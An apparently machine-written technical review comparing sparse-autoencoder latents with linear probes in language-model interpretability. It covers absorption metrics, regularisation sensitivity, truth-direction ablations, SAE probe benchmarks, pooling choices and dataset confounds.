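The published settings have no minimum cosine, so chance overlaps count towards the absorption score. Suppose the main latent fires at strength 1 and has a cosine of 0.6 with the probe direction p, while 60 unrelated latents fire at strength 1 in random directions. In 2,304 dimensions, about 30 of them have a positive cosine with p, averaging 0.017, and together contribute 0.5. The formula leaves out negative overlaps, so on a word where the positive ones slightly outweigh them, the score is about 0.45 even though nothing has been absorbed. Chance overlaps make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but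 they can't explain the main trend in SAEBench, since Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption in SAEs with more active latents.

Other papers set the cutoff differently. Chanin and colleagues required a cosine above 0.025, which about 1,900 of 16,384 random vectors would meet. They describe this cutoff as a first filter that takes little compute, and they relied mainly on their intervention to identify absorbing latents. The absorbing latents they found typically had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15, and about 130 of the random vectors would also exceed 0.05. *AbsTopK* (2025) uses 0.025 and also requires the absorbing latents to supply 40% of the projection. It attributes both values to SAEBench, whose published table gives −1 and 0 instead. Absorption rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

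A more basic objection is that the probe is itself an estimate, so SAEBench uses one imperfect estimate to judge another. A filter is the right kind of vector for this sum. In the truth and formality example, the probe (0.8, −0.6) correctly gives the formality latent a contribution of zero, whereas the mean difference would count formality as absorbing truth. But a heavily penalised probe doesn't fully cancel the interference, and a probe trained on few examples has components that arise by chance. Both errors give unrelated latents a contribution, so changing λ could change the same SAE's absorption score.

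First letters are a favourable case because the labels are certain and the vocabulary has plenty of examples. For concepts like deception, the probe's direction is much less reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) notes that nobody knows a language model's true features, so every such measure is a proxy. The audit covered six SAEBench measures, but not absorption. Two of the six, both based on probes, could give an SAE a worse score the longer it trained.

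Researchers can check probes and SAEs directly on synthetic activations built from known features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), logistic probes detected the known features better than the best SAE's latents did. This supports using a probe to decide whether a concept is present, but it doesn't test the probe's direction. When a probe direction matches no latent, the SAE may be at fault. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) packed 3,200 synthetic features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. Three common types of SAE explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of two settings.

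### Penalty strength and the best-matching latents

Even with the SAE and examples fixed, the list of matching latents depends on λ. Tiwari and colleagues measured this for the concept of truth in Gemma 2 9B Instruct, using an SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 20. They scored each latent by the absolute value of w·dᵢ and took the 30 highest. They compared the list from an unpenalised logistic probe with the lists at three values of C using the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

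| C | Jaccard index with the unpenalised list | Latents in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 23 of 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 18 of 30 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 4 of 30 |

Training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000 across the range of penalties. Interpreting the probe through its top latents would give almost entirely different accounts at the two ends of that range, and training accuracy would give little reason to prefer either. Tiwari and colleagues concluded that the features a logistic probe relies on are not well defined until someone chooses an arbitrary penalty, and they left the logistic probe out of their main experiments.

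Two things may exaggerate this result. If the training data was separable, the unpenalised probe's direction depended on when the solver stopped. Small changes in a probe's direction can also change which latents rank highest. For 16,384 random vectors in this model's 3,584 dimensions, the 30 largest absolute cosines with the probe would all lie between about 0.05 and 0.07, so a slight turn of the probe could reorder them. The cosine between the probe directions is a more stable measure of how much they differ.

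"Arbitrarily" is also a little too strong, since held-out examples can rule out some penalties. If several penalties perform equally well on held-out data, a researcher can compute the list of latents for each penalty and report only those that appear on every list.

### Ablating the latents that a probe picks out

For their interventions, Tiwari and colleagues used a truth direction from earlier work, whose method has no regularisation penalty to set. They regressed the activations on whether each statement was true and whether it was affirmative or negated, then kept the coefficients for truth. This direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Regressing activations on labels gives a pattern close to a difference in means, so the results don't carry over directly to logistic probe directions.

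Tiwari and colleagues gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". They ranked the latents first by the absolute value of w·dᵢ, and then by the gradient, meaning how much a small change in a latent's activation would change the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The two top-16 lists shared two latents and the two top-200 lists shared 22, compared with 0.02 and 2.4 expected by chance.

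They then subtracted the contributions of 16 latents at a time from the activation and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest absolute w·d | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
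| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers. The model kept answering "True" or "False" in every case, so the interventions had not simply broken it.

The latents with the highest w·d shifted the probe's score three times as much as those high on both rankings, but changed half as many answers. They also removed more of the activation's length (13.9% against 5.7%), so the size of the intervention doesn't explain why they changed fewer answers. This may be because the truth direction was a pattern. A pattern can have a large dot product with the decoder vector of an unrelated feature that overlaps with it, as in the truth and formality example.

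The most effective set also came from the probe. Tiwari and colleagues learned a weight for each latent so that the weighted contributions, fᵢ(w·dᵢ), reproduced the probe's score with as few latents as possible. Only three of the resulting 16 latents were also among the 16 with the highest w·d. Ranking by w·d ignores how strongly a latent fires, which is also why the "short" latent looked unimportant with a cosine of 0.12. A simpler way to include firing strength would be to rank latents by how much their average contribution differs between positive and negative examples.

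Their experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The truth direction affected the model's answers, and so did latents chosen with its help, but choosing latents by decoder alignment alone failed. When they removed the latents high on both rankings, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the effect wasn't a switch between lying and honesty.

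The latents high on both rankings had a built-in advantage, because the gradient ranking uses the same gap between "True" and "False" that decides the answer. But ranking by the gradient alone did no better than ranking by w·d, so this can't be the whole explanation. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, intervening on latents high on both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for latents high only on the probe's ranking, a smaller gap than in the main results. All the interventions on the model's answers used one model, one layer, one SAE and one task, so it is unclear how often ranking by w·d would mislead elsewhere.

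## Probes on raw activations against probes on SAE latents

A concept that matches no single latent may still be easy to read from several latents together. An SAE probe does this with a logistic classifier trained on latent activations instead of raw ones. Researchers hoped that SAE probes would classify more accurately, be easier to inspect and reveal concepts that nobody had labelled. A tuned probe on raw activations has usually matched or beaten the SAE probe on accuracy. Latents help more with inspection and discovery, though simple checks on an ordinary probe have found some of the same things.

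### Building an SAE probe

The usual recipe, which Kantamneni and colleagues used in 2025 and Tyagi and Heimersheim still used in October 2026, has three steps:

1. Run the language model on each training text and pass the activation through the SAE's encoder. This gives tens of thousands to a million latent activations, nearly all of them zero.
2. Subtract each latent's mean activation on the negative examples from its mean on the positives. Keep the k latents with the largest absolute differences.
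3. Fit a logistic probe to those k latents, usually with an L1 penalty whose strength is tuned on held-out examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues used k = 16 latents for probes that a person could read and k = 128 for accuracy. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, kept 1,000 latents and found that choosing L1 or L2 regularisation made no difference. Their best C was 0.1 for latents and 0.001 for raw activations, so using the same C for both would have made at least one of the probes worse.

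The second step uses the labels, so it must be repeated inside each cross-validation fold. It also favours latents that fire strongly. A latent that fires at strength 50 on one positive in ten and on no negatives has a mean difference of 5. One that fires at strength 2 on every positive and on no negatives has a mean difference of only 2, although it separates the classes perfectly.

Unlike an ordinary probe, an SAE probe has no single direction in activation space. Its score is

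v₁f₁(x) + … + vₖfₖ(x) + c

where fᵢ is a latent's activation and vᵢ its weight. Only active latents affect the score, so for small changes in x the probe acts like a linear probe whose weight vector is the weighted sum of the active latents' encoder vectors. Suppose two latents have encoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and weights 2 and −1. When both are active the probe's local weight vector is (2, −1), when only the first is active it is (2, 0), and when neither is active a small change in x has no effect on the score.

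### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether one sentence implies another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The probes used the last token's activation, at layer 20 for Gemma, where the baselines did best.

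Kantamneni and colleagues used five baselines on raw activations: L2-regularised logistic regression, unpenalised logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each had ten settings to choose from. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, then repeated this with SAE probes added to the candidates. If a raw probe scored 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test set, and an SAE probe scored 0.91 and 0.88, they would pick the SAE probe and the test result would fall by 0.01. The comparison measures what SAE probes add for someone who already has the standard tools and must choose a method without seeing the test set.

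With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, validation picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. This was the setting where they expected SAEs to help least, so they also tried four harder ones:

| Condition | Range tested | Result of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | No average gain |
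| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted inputs | 8 datasets with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

For label noise and shifted inputs, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation examples no longer resembled the test examples and so were not a reliable basis for choosing a method.

The SAEs and k were chosen using average test scores, which slightly favoured the SAE probes. When the training set was tiny and several methods had perfect validation scores, the tie was also broken in favour of an SAE probe. But including several SAE probes made it more likely that one would get the best validation score by luck and then do worse on the test set. This can't explain the overall result, because logistic regression also had a higher mean AUROC than the SAE probes when the methods were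 compared directly.

The Llama tests, which left out shifted inputs, also showed no average gain. This is weaker evidence about what a good SAE could do, because the Llama SAE had only 55 active latents on average, and on Gemma, probes on sparser SAEs performed worse.

The "living room" dataset, where the task is to detect whether a sentence contains that phrase, shows how a latent can fail when the inputs change. One Gemma latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when the test sentences were translated into French. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one. The latent represented something closer to an English phrase than to a kind of room, which could not be seen from the English data alone.

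### Pooling over tokens

Earlier work had been more favourable to SAE probes. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., October 2024) reported preliminary experiments at Anthropic in which SAE probes did slightly better than probes on raw activations on synthetic data about biological weapons. Both kinds of probe used max-pooling, which takes the largest value of each probe input over all tokens in the text.

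Max-pooling suits latents better than raw coordinates. A latent's maximum shows whether its feature was strong anywhere in the text, but the maxima of raw coordinates can come from different tokens and combine into an activation that no token had. Suppose a concept lies along (0.6, 0.8). A text with token activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) pools to (3, 3), which scores 4.2 along the concept direction, although neither token scores above 2.4. A text with one token at (1.8, 2.4) scores 3, although that token lies exactly along the concept direction.

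Kantamneni and colleagues therefore added a better baseline, which learns where in the text to look. It has two weight vectors. For each token, q·x determines the token's share of the total through a softmax, which turns the values into positive shares that sum to 1. The probe's score is then the average of v·x weighted by these shares. They compared the methods on a random sample of datasets with k = 128:

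| Comparison | Datasets won by SAE probes |
|---|---|
| Last token only, for both | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled SAE probes against last-token baselines | 19.6% |
| Last-token or pooled versions of both, with attention pooling for the baselines | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent improvement came from giving the SAE probe the whole text but the baseline only one token. Pooling may still help latents somewhat, since 8.7% is above 2.2%, but the win counts are small. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

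Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, did find that max-pooled SAE probes outperformed probes on raw activations. They used a version of ChatGPT-4o and an SAE with about half a million latents that they had further trained on chat conversations. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. The raw probes they describe used the last token or max-pooling, so it's unclear whether raw probes with attention pooling would have performed as well as the SAE probes.

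Tillman and Mossing also probed the encoder's outputs before the step that sets most of them to zero. With max-pooling, this worked as well as using the sparse latents, so sparsity was not necessary for the gain. At a single token these outputs are linear in the activation, so a probe on them is a linear probe whose weights are restricted to combinations of the chosen encoder vectors. Max-pooling over tokens makes the probe nonlinear. They recommend the SAE method only when there is no compute to spare during monitoring. Otherwise they prefer to add a question about the category to the prompt and train a probe on the resulting raw activations.

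Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, also reported better results with SAE features than with raw activations or word counts. Their classifiers reached a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) above 0.8. They trained logistic regression on all the latents of public SAEs for Gemma models and varied the pooling, but their raw baseline used only the last token. They also tried replacing each latent with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues got worse probes when they did this to their pooled latents.

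Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the disagreement between these two papers to pooling alone, since both tested pooled latents. The models, datasets, selection of latents and classifiers also differed. The evidence does establish that a stronger baseline removed more than half of the SAE probes' wins within Kantamneni and colleagues' own experiment.

### Newer SAE designs

A poor result for SAE probes could be due to flaws in the SAEs available at the time. To check this, Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs gave slightly higher probing accuracy, but the trend was not statistically significant.

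A change to the encoder made a larger difference in 2026. Because an ordinary encoder takes a dot product, longer activations make every well-aligned latent fire more strongly. The language model mostly ignores that length, because a normalisation step rescales the activation before each attention or MLP layer reads it. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, therefore replaced the dot product with

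‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, w)

up to a learned scale and offset, where w is the encoder vector. Setting a to 1 gives the ordinary dot product and setting it to 0 uses only the angle. Training settled on about 0.26. Compare an activation of length 100 that has a cosine of 0.2 with the encoder vector and one of length 20 with a cosine of 0.8. The dot product ranks the long one higher, 20 against 16. With a = 0.26 the better-aligned one wins, 1.74 against 0.66.

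They trained both kinds of SAE on Qwen3-8B and used SAEBench to find the single latent that best predicted the label in each of eight datasets. Mean accuracy rose from 0.667 with the ordinary SAE to 0.808 with the other, and to 0.813 when each latent learned its own value of a. Both kinds reconstructed the activations equally well. The gain came largely from latents that had no counterpart in the ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE's unmatched latents fired 22 times as often on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations as on the quarter with the shortest, which suggests that they were detecting activation length rather than content.

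The improvement was largest for recognising human and programming languages, but the ordinary SAE did 3.5 percentage points better on sentiment. With five latents instead of one, the new SAE's overall lead narrowed to 9.4 points. These results show that the new SAE is a better source of single-latent classifiers than the ordinary one, but not that it beats a raw probe. Raw probes averaged 95.6% on SAEBench's eight datasets, though with Gemma 2 2B.

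### New combinations of concepts

That 95.6% comes from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that both kinds of probe can learn which concepts tend to occur together in training and then fail on combinations they have not seen.

For example, three features can share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart at a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Every training text contains either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, always at strength 1, and the two kinds are equally common. The label is whether feature 1 is present. All positives lie at (0.5, 0.87) and all negatives at (−1, 0), so a probe separates them perfectly. A new text with features 1 and 3 lies at (0.5, −0.87), exactly on the probe's dividing line, so the probe gives it a probability of one half whatever the penalty strength.

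An SAE can fail on the same text because it can rebuild the training data perfectly with one latent for each pair, and neither latent fires on the new combination. But someone who knew the three original vectors could solve the problem, because a₁ and a₃ are the only two that add up to (0.5, −0.87) with positive strengths.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations built from 50 to 10,000 features. When they used the true vectors to search for the few active features in each activation, probes on the results were about 97% accurate on new combinations of features at every size. When the vectors had to be learned, a slower classical method worked well with up to 500 features. A probe on its output was 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a probe on raw activations. With thousands of features, the classical method also learned poor vectors, and the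 probe on its output was less accurate than the one on raw activations. SAEs gave no consistent advantage at any size.

Replacing the SAE's encoder with the slower search but keeping its decoder vectors didn't meaningfully improve recovery, so the main fault was in the vectors the SAE had learned. A better encoder can't separate two features that the SAE's dictionary has merged.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues considered a million possible concepts with 100 active at once. Using bounds like those of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, they estimated that the search needs roughly 920 dimensions and linear readout needs roughly 20,000. These figures leave out unknown constants, so they indicate the size of the gap but not whether a given model has enough dimensions for either method.

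On real activations, the differences were much smaller. On the eight SAEBench datasets with Gemma 2 2B, mean accuracy was 95.8% for the classical method, 95.6% for raw activations and 94.6% for the SAE. On the much smaller Pythia 70M, SAE and raw probes tied at 92.2%. Neither these tests nor any public text benchmark contains deliberately withheld combinations, so the failure on new combinations has so far been shown only on synthetic data.

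### Inspecting what a probe uses

A probe on raw activations has thousands of weights on coordinates that mean nothing individually. An SAE probe with k = 16 has 16 weights, each on a latent that may already have a description on a public site. A language model usually writes these descriptions from the texts on which the latent fires most strongly.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected descriptions of the best single latent for many of their datasets. Some descriptions fit the task well. The latent that best identified basketball players, with an AUROC of 0.94, was described as firing on basketball teams and players. Other descriptions did not fit, such as "names of researchers and scientific authors" for a latent with an AUROC of 0.99 on places in Italy. In such cases, the classifier may have found a spurious cue or the description may simply be wrong, and finding out which takes further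 tests.

Descriptions were also an unreliable guide to which latents to keep. For "living room", OpenAI's o1 ranked the eight leading latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC on French text by just 0.024. The latent o1 ranked last, described as firing on laboratory equipment, had the highest French AUROC of the eight (0.65). Removing latents by description helped on a second dataset but not on a third.

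Another difficulty is that the latents can depend on chance in the SAE's training. In many language models, a few tokens have massive activations, values so large that nearly all the variance lies along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs trained from different random starting points reconstruct this direction from different sets of latents. They ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE.

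To fix this, they removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Yet the average accuracy of 20-latent probes on four text datasets changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether an SAE's most important latents are reproducible. Even after the correction, only 44–68% of all latents recurred in another run, so anyone who explains a classifier by naming its latents should check that similar ones appear in a second SAE.

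### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

Because an SAE trains without labels, ranking its latents on a dataset can turn up properties that the dataset's own labels don't mention.

One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets contrasts human writing with text from ChatGPT. A latent that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. This led them to check the last characters of the texts, and they found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. This is the same kind of confound as the full stop in the earlier example of false statements, but it came from a published dataset. In three datasets of news topics, a single latent that appeared to track text length had an AUROC of about 0.99. Its automatic description mentioned mathematical and programming notation, so the description alone would not have been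 enough to identify the cue.

The raw probe could also reveal the punctuation cue. Kantamneni and colleagues ran it over more than 2.5 million tokens of ordinary text and found that the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation. The SAE was more convenient because its latents and the tools for viewing them already existed. It can also separate cues that a single probe direction mixes together.

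An SAE latent also helped Kantamneni and colleagues find bad labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of English sentences marked as grammatical or not. The latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including some labelled grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. They then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the new ones. On the sentences whose labels had changed, the single latent was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which was clearly more accurate than logistic regression on raw activations.

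This is the best result for latents in the paper, and it makes sense that a classifier with only one input would reproduce fewer labelling errors. But the three classifiers were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse where the original labels were right. The new labels are also uncertain. One of the supposedly mislabelled sentences that activated the latent most strongly ends "and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but grammatical English. The raw probe also picked out clearly ungrammatical sentences with the wrong label.

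In all these cases, the search started from a labelled dataset and ranked latents by how well they predicted the labels. It found new cues in existing datasets, so this is weaker evidence about discovering concepts from unlabelled text. A dictionary can also lack a latent for a concept that a probe predicts easily. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which studied a particle physics model, a linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests for that concept.

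Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a tuned supervised probe when the target is known. They think the case for an SAE is strongest when one set of latents can serve many different questions. Even then, researchers need labelled examples to confirm that a latent represents the concept it seems to, and they can use the same examples to train an ordinary probe.
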